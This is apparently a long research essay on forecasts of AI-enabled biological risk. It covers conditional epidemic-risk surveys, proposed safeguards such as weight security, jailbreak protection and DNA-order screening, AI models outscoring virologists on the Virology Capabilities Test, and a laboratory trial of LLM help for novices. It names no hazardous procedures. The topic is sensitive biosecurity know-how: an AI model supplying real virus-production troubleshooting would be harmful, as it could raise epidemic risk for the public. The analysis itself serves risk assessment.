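A conditional forecast is what someone would believe after learning that an event had happened, which can differ from the effect of the event itself. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, years earlier than most people expected, AI as a whole would probably be advancing faster than expected too. By 2028, models might also be much better at planning or designing experiments. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may come from expecting this broader progress, in which case making models refuse virology questions would not remove all of the rise.

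The influenza scenario gives some support for this reading. Half of non-experts being able to make a virus is a far more direct danger than a high score on written questions, yet the median risk forecast was slightly lower, at 1.25% compared with 1.5%. The difference could be chance, and influenza is only one virus, while help with troubleshooting might apply to many. Still, if forecasters had considered only what each ability would let people do, one would expect a much higher forecast for the influenza scenario.

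This scenario also raised the risk surprisingly little, only about fourfold. In a model like Righetti's, the risk of an attack is proportional to the number of people who can make a virus, if the other steps stay the same. That number should grow far more than fourfold if half of non-experts can make one.

One possible explanation is that much of the baseline comes from accidents in professional laboratories, which wouldn't become more common. If accidents made up 0.2 of the baseline's 0.3 percentage points, the risk from attacks would rise about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1.05%. The experts may also have thought that very few people want to start an epidemic, or that most newly capable people would fail at later steps. Or they may have given answers that felt moderately higher than the baseline, without calculating them.

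Parry and colleagues found an even weaker link between laboratory uplift and risk. Their forecasters expected the risk to be twice as high if a repeat of the laboratory trial with novices found a fivefold uplift. Only a small share of novices could still succeed with a fivefold uplift, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Reaching the milestone early might also change what people think it means. A virologist who assumed that an AI would need real practical understanding to do well on the VCT might decide, after seeing o3 do well, that the test was less demanding than it looked. That would be a reason to give an estimate below 1.5%, but it could also be an excuse for not changing one's mind, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they had said they would.

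Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, told TIME that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk". That fairly modest conclusion seems about right, because the evidence that AI raises the risk is much stronger than the evidence for how much.

### Could safeguards cancel the increase?

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. With half of non-experts able to synthesise influenza, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% once the forecasters also assumed two groups of measures:

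- **Restrictions on AI models.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, and would have to protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- **Screening of DNA orders.** Major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to check both their customers and what they order.

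Together these would cancel about nine-tenths of the increase. An epidemic in this survey kills more than 100,000 people, so a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save more than 850 lives a year on average. The number would probably be far higher, since some epidemics would kill many more than 100,000 people.

The 0.4% is almost as low as the baseline, but this comparison slightly overstates how well the safeguards offset the risk from AI, because screening DNA orders would also stop some people who don't use AI. If the same measures lowered the baseline to, say, 0.2%, AI would still double the remaining risk. A fairer comparison would need forecasts for a world with the safeguards but without the AI capability.

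The package is also quite demanding. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computers and remove its protections, so a rule to keep weights private would be much weaker if it covered only some developers. TIME noted in July 2025 that companies that make synthetic DNA had no legal duty to screen the sequences they received. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains that executive orders by President Biden and President Trump tied US federal funding to using suppliers that screen. It argues that screening should be compulsory everywhere, with matching rules across countries to avoid loopholes, and that the work is not on track to be effective before high-risk AI models are widely available.

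So the 0.4% is a forecast of what the measures would achieve if governments and companies adopted them, not of how likely they are to do so. It is also unclear how well the forecasters could judge the measures' effect, because estimating how often people get around a model's protections takes knowledge of computer security, which few biologists or superforecasters have.

### Why nobody can score these forecasts

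A quiet 2028 would hardly favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, because each year without an epidemic shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012. Even if the true risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 quiet years in a row to favour the lower forecast by ten to one:

(0.997 ÷ 0.985)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 10

The chance of seeing no epidemic in those 190 years is 57% if the annual risk is 0.3%, as the lower forecast has it, and about 6% if it is 1.5%. An epidemic in any given year is five times as likely under the higher forecast, so it would take about 133 years without one to offset the evidence from a single epidemic.

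Comparing the two groups would be even harder, because their medians were similar. If one group said 0.3% and the other 0.4%, it would take about 2,300 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favor the lower forecast by ten to one. Nobody could run even the shorter test, because AI, vaccines and the number of people with laboratory skills all change from year to year. The year 2028 therefore provides only one observation, and later years can't add to it because theyearly risk will have changed.

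Researchers could get more evidence by asking many questions at once. If the same two forecasters disagreed in the same way about 190 unrelated rare events, one year without any of them would be as informative as 190 years without an epidemic. That would show who tends to exaggerate small risks. But skill at judging the risk of a dam failure or a bank collapse may not carry over to judging the risk of a bioweapon.

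Another option is to ask about more common events. If the rival forecasts were 3% and 15% instead of 0.3% and 1.5%, about 17 years without an event would be enough. Questions about smaller outbreaks or infections in laboratory staff might work, although forecasters who are right about small accidents may not be right about large attacks.

Consistency is easier to check than accuracy because it doesn't depend on what happens. Researchers can ask each person for the chance of the milestone, the risk with it and the risk without it, and see whether those answers imply the person's baseline forecast. Consistency checks can catch careless forecasts, such as the XPT experts' median of zero large attacks by 2050 alongside their 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by the same date. But they can't show that a forecast is right, since someone who multiplied all their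 probabilities by ten could still be consistent.

### Forecasts of wider harm from AI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about AI disasters of all kinds in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts specialize in AI rather than biology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth wave of questions, which ran in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about an event of this modest size, so they don't always give the lowest estimates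 of danger.

Most forecasters were thinking mainly of risks other than epidemics. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which could include biological attacks, came up less often, at about the same rate as transport accidents.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

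| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk for both 2050 and 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, similar to the rise in the biology study. For 2030, it is more than twelve times as high. The 0.3% in the middle row is not comparable with the 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic, because it covers several years, any kind of AI disaster and a death toll thousands of times larger.

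For these questions the Forecasting Research Institute did calculate each person's ratio before taking the median. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others saw large risks that had little to do with it. The former might count an engineered pandemic as an AI catastrophe when the latter would not, so it is hard to work out how much of the total is biological.

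The choice of experts seems to have mattered here too. In 2026, without any assumption about AI progress, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In the XPT, the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 9%. The LEAP experts were therefore much closer to the XPT superforecasters than to the XPT experts, although the surveys were four years apart and had different panels.

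The question about smaller AI disasters will be easier to check than any of the others, but the answer will be only weak evidence about which group forecasts better. The superforecasters gave such an event a 70% chance of happening by 2050, and the experts gave it 62%. The outcome will therefore be only 1.13 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast if the event happens, and 1.27 times as likely under the experts' forecast if it doesn't.

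## Why did both groups expect AI to match virologists years later than it did?

OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team of virologists on the VCT by April 2025, but the median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had expected this to happen after 2030. The forecasts alone don't show why respondents expected it so late, but what SecureBio has since published about the test makes some explanations much more likely than others.

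### What the test measures

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test that SecureBio built to measure the kind of help a researcher needs when an experiment fails, which exam-style questions about facts don't capture. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. They focus on virology methods that someone could misuse, but leave out a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

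In the multiple-choice version, each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. To get any credit, a person or model has to pick every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would succeed about one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 on a question with ten.

SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions chosen to fit their specialties. They averaged 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions.

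Virologists averaged 22.1% under strict scoring, which counts a question as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If each question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, a virologist who judged 80% of statements correctly would get only 21% of questions fully right (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Someone who judged 89% correctly would get 44%. The gap between the average virologist and o3 could therefore come from o3 making about half as many mistakes, which is a big improvement but a less dramatic one than the scores suggest.

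### Why the milestone used teams

Beating virologists who work alone isn't a very demanding standard, because in practice people ask their colleagues for help. The survey therefore set a higher standard, which was to match the best score among five teams of virologists. No such score existed while the survey was open. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant in March 2025, after the survey had closed, to measure how a group of experts performs on the test. The institute and SecureBio then compared the teams' results with o3's and found that o3 could already match the top team.

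Teams should do much better than individuals on a test like this. If three of the imaginary virologists who judge 80% of statements correctly vote on each one, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This raises the share of questions they get fully right from 21% to 46%. Real colleagues would gain less because they share some mistaken beliefs. Choosing the best of five teams raises the standard further. If team scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean.

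SecureBio explains the AI scores in a similar way. The correct answers are the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks LLMs are good at finding this consensus because they have learned from the writing of very many specialists. A model that works like a crowd should beat most individuals and do about as well as a good team.

### The forecasts and how far off they were

Most experts thought the AI capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Its summary doesn't give a separate date for each group, but reports that experts and superforecasters both expected to wait until 2030. AI matched virologists within about four months of the survey's start, so both groups seem to have been wrong by about five years or more. One group may have been a little closer, but a survey with only 22 superforecasters couldn't reliably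 show a small difference.

AI has probably also met a second milestone, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats, though the institute's evidence for this is weaker than its direct comparison for the VCT. Both milestones are written tests of biological knowledge, so an AI that passed one early would be more likely to pass the other.

A late median isn't proof of bad forecasting by itself. Someone whose median estimate is 2031 might still give a 10% chance that AI will match virologists in 2025, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. All 68 forecasts were also about the same event, so this is closer to one miss than to 68 separate ones. But bad luck is a less convincing explanation because both groups had underestimated AI in the same way in the XPT.

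Strictly speaking, o3 may not have met the milestone, because the question was when AI would *outperform* the best team, and the institute reports only that o3 matched it. A judge who required that might have waited for a later model, but SecureBio's scores show that the wait would probably have been short.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
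| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, it outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have done so. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as approximately 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra's score was the highest SecureBio had seen. If the best team's score was close to o3's 43.8%, AI was clearly ahead by April 2026 at the latest.

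SecureBio's figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI ran the test itself and got 55.8%, or 63.1% if it counted refusals as correct. The difference suggests that the model refused about 7% of the questions. Safety training can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, and ignoring this could also lead a forecaster to predict the milestone too late.

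### Did the forecasters know how good AI already was?

The best-supported explanation is that both groups probably didn't know AI had already matched virologists. The first LLM to beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about ten months before the survey opened. SecureBio only published its results in April 2025, so the forecasters couldn't have looked them up.

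Even SecureBio's researchers wrote that they hadn't expected to find that LLMs had begun to surpass virologists a year earlier. They had designed the test and worked on AI and biology full time, so it is understandable that molecular biologists and geopolitical forecasters didn't know either.

Many virologists may also have had little contact with LLMs, and so few chances to notice them improving. SecureBio asked some VCT participants whether an LLM that matched their own performance would make them more productive in the laboratory, and almost all expected large gains. When it then asked whether they used LLMs in their work, every one of them said no.

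That is only indirect evidence about the forecasters, because the institute recruited its experts separately. It also doesn't explain the superforecasters' dates. They aren't virologists, and the survey results don't show how much they used LLMs or whether they had tried them on biology.

### Did they expect progress to be too slow?

People often forecast by assuming that past rates of change will continue. That would have worked quite well here for anyone with the right data. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold in those 29 months, an average doubling time of less than 15 months.

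Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 had known that rate and had also known that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in October 2024. At one doubling every 14.5 months, the score would reach o3's 43.8% in:

14.5 × log₂(43.8 ÷ 33.6) ≈ 5.5 months

That points to about April 2025, the month o3 matched the virologists. The match is a bit closer than it should be, since the rate comes from only part of the test and was calculated using o3's own result. But a forecaster could have been off by a factor of three and still given a date in early 2026.

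To put the milestone after 2030, the same forecaster would have had to expect AI to gain about ten points in more than six years, or less than two points a year. AI had been improving much faster than that for two years. Someone who knew the scores is unlikely to have predicted such a sudden slowdown, so pessimism about the rate of progress can't be the whole explanation. Most of the forecasters must have thought that AI had much further to go, because they either underestimated the models or overestimated the virologists.

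A belief in slow progress probably contributed, as it seems to have in the XPT. Participants there underestimated AI even on tests whose current scores were public, so not knowing how well AI already scored can't explain their errors.

### Did the question sound harder than it was?

"Matching a top team of virologists" sounds close to the limit of human ability. Someone who pictured a team getting 90% of the questions right would have expected a long wait, even with a realistic view of AI progress. Between April 2025 and September 2026, the top score in the table rose by about ten points a year. At that rate, going from 33.6% to 90% would take:

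(90 − 33.6) ÷ 10 ≈ 5.6 years

Counted from October 2024, this gives mid-2030, roughly what the forecasters predicted. They could therefore have been right about how fast AI would improve but wrong about how well virologists would perform.

SecureBio made this kind of mistake, since individual experts were worse at identifying the consensus answer than it had expected. The forecasters may have made it too, but that is conjecture. To confirm it, we would need to know what they thought the top team would score. If they guessed near 45%, this explanation would be wrong, and their mistake must have been mainly about the models.

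### Did they think troubleshooting needs experience at the bench?

Much of what laboratory workers know is tacit, meaning that they learn it by doing the work or from colleagues and rarely write it down. A biologist might reasonably have expected an AI trained on text to lack such knowledge, and the VCT's questions were chosen to depend on it. The results suggest that a lot of this knowledge does exist in writing but is scattered across many sources, among which SecureBio mentions papers, online forums and patents. No single person would read them all, so the knowledge seems to come only from experience.

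If this belief were the main cause, experts who work in laboratories should have given later dates than the superforecasters, who have no laboratory experience to generalise from. The institute reports no such pattern, though its summary doesn't break the dates down by group. The belief also can't explain why people underestimated AI on mathematics, which needs no laboratory. It may have added a few years to some experts' forecasts, but it probably isn't the only reason two groups with such different backgrounds made the same mistake.

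Researchers could tell these explanations apart next time with little extra work. Before asking for a date, they could ask each forecaster to estimate how the best current model and the best human team would score on the test. They could then tell half of the forecasters the true scores and see how far their dates move. If the dates moved to within a year or two, the problem would be missing information, and publishing test results faster would mostly fix it. If they hardly moved, the problem would be the forecasters' view of how fast AI improves.

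### Has the error persisted?

Forecasters still seem to expect fairly little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for AI benchmarks from LEAP, the institute's long-running panel. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, by 2030. The institute calls this substantial disagreement and hopes to learn which forecasters are the most accurate and what they believe about other topics.

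Whether those medians are too low is a separate question. AI progress could prove a 2030 forecast too low before then, but nobody can call it correct until 2030, so shorter-term questions are more useful here. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later wave that included near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That wave also repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating a question can show whether people revise their views after being surprised, though a revision isn't necessarily an improvement.

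Forecasters did better in another survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for several AI tests with the results at the end of the year.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
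| Cybench (hacking challenges) | – | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI also judged the forecasts basically right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software engineering. All three results in the table were above the forecast, though by less than a point on FrontierMath. On OSWorld, the forecasters anticipated about three quarters of the improvement. These are respectable forecasts, with errors much smaller than five years.

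The respondents were different people, so this doesn't show that the experts and superforecasters in the biology survey have improved. These respondents also had an easier job, because they were forecasting only about a year ahead on tests with known scores. But the comparison supports the idea that missing information was a large part of the problem with the VCT forecasts. People can forecast AI progress fairly well when they know where it stands, at least over a year. The comparison is weak evidence about forecasts for 2030, where a small error in the assumed rate of progress has several years to build up.

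### Does a high score mean much?

A sceptic could say that none of this matters because the VCT is only a written test. A benchmark score alone does not provide a sound theory of how AI would increase biological risk, or a robust method for testing that theory. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that both are needed to determine whether AI increases the risk.

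SecureBio largely accepts this. It says the VCT doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, because the test covers only standard methods that scientists use every day for good purposes. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk as an open question.

The VCT differs from laboratory work in several ways. The people who wrote the questions already knew which details of a failed experiment were worth reporting, and a novice might not. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and LLMs can get a novice to the point where expert advice is needed. This may be true, but the VCT doesn't test it, or whether someone can physically carry out the advice. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, LLMs helped novices less than the forecasters had expected. So a virologist who thought troubleshooting needs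 experience at the bench could have been partly right about laboratory work despite being wrong about the test.

The choice of test also matters. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with those of human experts. For the first three tests in the table, the expert score is about the 80th percentile of experts. For the last, it is the score the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

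| Test | Experts | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory procedures) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA (published laboratory procedures) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On ProtocolQA, the model was still behind strong human experts in September 2026, even with every refusal counted as a success. If the survey had used this test for its milestone, the late forecasts might still look reasonable. This is a reason not to treat the VCT result as showing that AI has caught up with biologists in general. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI was up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most of the evidence on written advice agrees with the VCT result,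 with ProtocolQA as the exception.

Progress has also been uneven across tests. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the VCT, but slightly worse on a test about dangerous human pathogens (65.9% compared with 66.5%) and worse on a test of very rare biological knowledge (61.6% compared with 67.6%). Extending the trend on one test would therefore have given the wrong answer for the others.

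But the sceptic's objection doesn't excuse the errors in the date forecasts. Forecasters were predicting when AI would reach a certain score on a particular test, and those who thought the test was a poor guide to real ability had, if anything, a reason to expect AI to reach that score sooner. The objection is much stronger against the conditional forecasts, where forecasters had to judge how much a high score would add to the risk of an epidemic.

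The error in timing matters regardless of how useful the test is, because a government that relied on these dates to decide when to require safeguards would have planned for the 2030s. Even the test results came late, published about 14 months after the release of the first model to beat the median virologist.

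## Which group better predicted how much AI helps novices in a laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to test whether novices can use an LLM's advice in a laboratory, which the VCT doesn't test. Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the trial's results. The superforecasters came closest, though they too expected AI to help the novices much more than it did. The size of their lead over the experts depends on which numbers one compares.

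### What happened in the trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the newest LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters. The trial lasted eight weeks.

The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (making a harmless virus). Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and nobody to ask for help. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

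In the internet-only group, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) finished all three core tasks, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the LLM group. These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. At the success rate in the internet-only group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

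LLMs seemed to help with parts of the work. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives 16 out of 17.) This is less impressive than it sounds, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who gets far into a task has also completed the earlier ones.

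After the planned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included pipetting and measuring RNA, in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For finishing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. These are probably the best available estimates of the benefit, but both ranges include 1, which would mean no benefit.

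### Whose forecasts were closest?

The table compares the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected with the result, and with the rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last two columns compare the two success rates in each row.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | +8 | 2.0 |
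| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | 2.8% to 14.5% | 2.0% to 12.6% | −9.9 to +6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The intervals for the two success rates use Wilson's formula, which works well for small counts. If a share p of n people succeed, the interval is:

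(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the internet-only group, the superforecasters' median is inside the interval and the virologists' is about twice the upper limit. For the LLM group, both medians are outside the interval. If the true success rate with LLMs had been 16.2%, as the superforecasters' median implies, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been only about 0.3%. The superforecasters were therefore right only about how novices would do without AI, and the virologists were far off for both groups.

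Parry and colleagues place the biosecurity experts between the other two groups. Superforecasters and biosecurity experts together had medians of 10% without LLMs and 20% with them, and the two kinds of expert together had medians of 20% and 40%. The median of two groups combined has to lie between the medians of the separate groups, so the biosecurity experts' own medians must have been about 10% to 20% without LLMs and 20% to 40% with them. They also overestimated the LLM group, and their median for the internet-only group may or may not have been inside that group's interval.

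The trial's planners did worse than the superforecasters, although they had run pilot tests and consulted experts.

### Could the superforecasters' lead be luck?

None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gives p = 0.73 for the internet-only forecasts and p = 0.24 for the LLM forecasts. Comparing virologists with everyone else gives p = 0.18 for the internet-only forecasts and p = 0.065 for the LLM forecasts.

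These t-tests compare averages, so they are not a very good way to check the difference between medians of 8.2% and 20%. A few superforecasters with very high forecasts could have pulled their group's average up towards the experts', even if the typical superforecaster gave a much lower figure. That could explain the 0.73 despite the gap between the medians.

Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples at random from the people who answered and recalculates the medians. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems a little generous, since it changed in up to a quarter of the samples. But the test was quite demanding, because three groups had to stay in the same order on two questions,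 and the gap between superforecasters and virologists alone was probably more stable.

The best evidence for a real difference in accuracy between the groups is Parry and colleagues' ranking of the most accurate people. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy did not depend on group, the top 15 would include, on average, about six superforecasters, six biosecurity experts and three virologists. The chance of ten or more superforecasters would be about 1.6%, and the chance of no virologists about 1.5%.

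These percentages overstate the case somewhat. Parry and colleagues had tried other cut-offs, and they acknowledge that the choice of 15 people was arbitrary. The scoring also rewards people for giving ranges of the right width. Superforecasters have practised this forecasting skill and most virologists haven't, but it is different from understanding what novices can do in a laboratory.

The superforecasters may also have done better because of a habit of expecting less from new technology than experts do, as they tended to in the XPT. That habit would have helped here because the right answers were low, but it would hurt them in a trial where LLMs turned out to be very useful. All the forecasts were about a single trial, so there is no way to tell this habit apart from good judgement.

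### Does the answer depend on the measure?

The virologists predicted the ratio between novices' success rates with and without AI much better than the superforecasters did. Their median forecasts imply that LLMs would make novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated with their model for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. However, the virologists expected about five times as many novices to succeed without AI as actually did.

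This is only weak evidence that the virologists predicted better, because the range around the model's estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which is also consistent with a doubling. The planned comparison gave a ratio of 0.79, again closer to the virologists' forecast, but its interval includes both forecasts.

The ratio also depends on who counts as an expert. The two kinds of expert together had medians of 20% and 40%, which imply the same doubling as the superforecasters' medians. So any advantage on this measure was limited to the 17 virologists.

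As with the epidemic forecasts, the ratio of the two medians may differ from the ratio a typical respondent expected. Suppose three people forecast success rates of 10%, 30% and 40% without LLMs and, in the same order, 40%, 90% and 40% with them. The medians are 30% and 40%, like the virologists', and their ratio is 1.3. But the three people expected LLMs to multiply success by 4, 3 and 1, so the median ratio is 3.

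The difference in percentage points gives almost a tie. The superforecasters' medians are 8 points apart and the virologists' are 10, while the interval for the true difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9. Both were too high, and the superforecasters were slightly closer. (This comparison uses medians too, so the same caution applies.)

In a risk model like Righetti's, the number of extra people who could make a virus because of AI depends on the difference between the success rates with and without AI. The ratio of those rates shows how many times larger the capable group becomes, which is useful when there is already a good estimate of the risk without AI. The success rate itself matters for making that estimate, and the virologists were furthest off on it.

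There is therefore fairly good evidence that the superforecasters judged the difficulty of laboratory work better than the virologists did, but only weak evidence that they judged the effect of AI better.

### Why did virologists expect so much of novices?

Surprisingly, the virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions of how beginners would do. Parry and colleagues don't report the virologists' reasons, so what follows is conjecture.

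Virologists mostly see beginners who have help. A new student in a laboratory can watch a colleague, ask questions and get a mistake corrected the same day. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that basic laboratory skills are easier to learn than people tend to think. Their evidence includes iGEM, a competition in which 7,500 students, some still at school, engineer biological systems each year. Someone who has seen students do this might well expect three in ten novices to succeed in the trial. But students in such competitions usually have teachers or mentors and have chosen to do biology.

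They may also have overestimated how much time participants had. The trial lasted eight weeks but consisted of 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is slightly less than four weeks of full-time work. Jia and colleagues estimate that a person needs days to learn manual techniques with supervision, weeks to learn them without it, and weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order. By those estimates, most of the trial's participants would have run out of time.

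The virologists may also have found it hard to judge three tasks together. If success at each task were independent, a 30% chance of finishing all three would mean a chance of about 67% at each one, which might sound reasonable for work that virologists do routinely. In the internet-only group, the actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group finished all three, because people who did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A good forecast therefore had to account for some novices being much more able than the rest, as well as the difficulty of each task.

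Superforecasters wouldn't have had memories of successful students to mislead them. They may have reasoned that most beginners fail at difficult work that nobody teaches them. That plausibly explains why their forecasts for the internet-only group were better, but not why they expected LLMs to double the success rate.

### Why did everyone expect more from LLMs?

People often overestimate the effect of a treatment. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters did so, on average, for social science experiments. People may also find it easier to imagine how a tool would help than how it would get in the way.

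Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to LLMs came to think the LLMs were helping them less, while those without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Like the participants without access, the forecasters had to imagine the help instead of trying it. Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do a procedure helped more than reading about it. Among participants with access, heavier LLM users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

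The trial's planners were also wrong about where LLMs would help. The table compares the success rates they assumed for each task with the actual rates. (The actual rates for cloning and virus production follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

| Task | Planned, without LLMs | Planned, with LLMs | Actual, without LLMs | Actual, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
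| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |

They expected LLMs to make the most difference to cloning and the least to cell culture. But cell culture had the largest gain, and the LLM group did slightly worse at cloning.

Part of the reason is that the LLMs' advice on cloning was often wrong. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the LLMs (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Before cloning, participants had to choose the right materials and approach, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the LLM group got the materials right and only 12 of them then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

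The reanalysis of the notebooks, however, is good evidence that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Many people had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four used the wrong approach. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, which gives a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. The 41% may understate how hard the hands-on work is, since people who planned well may also have been better at the bench.

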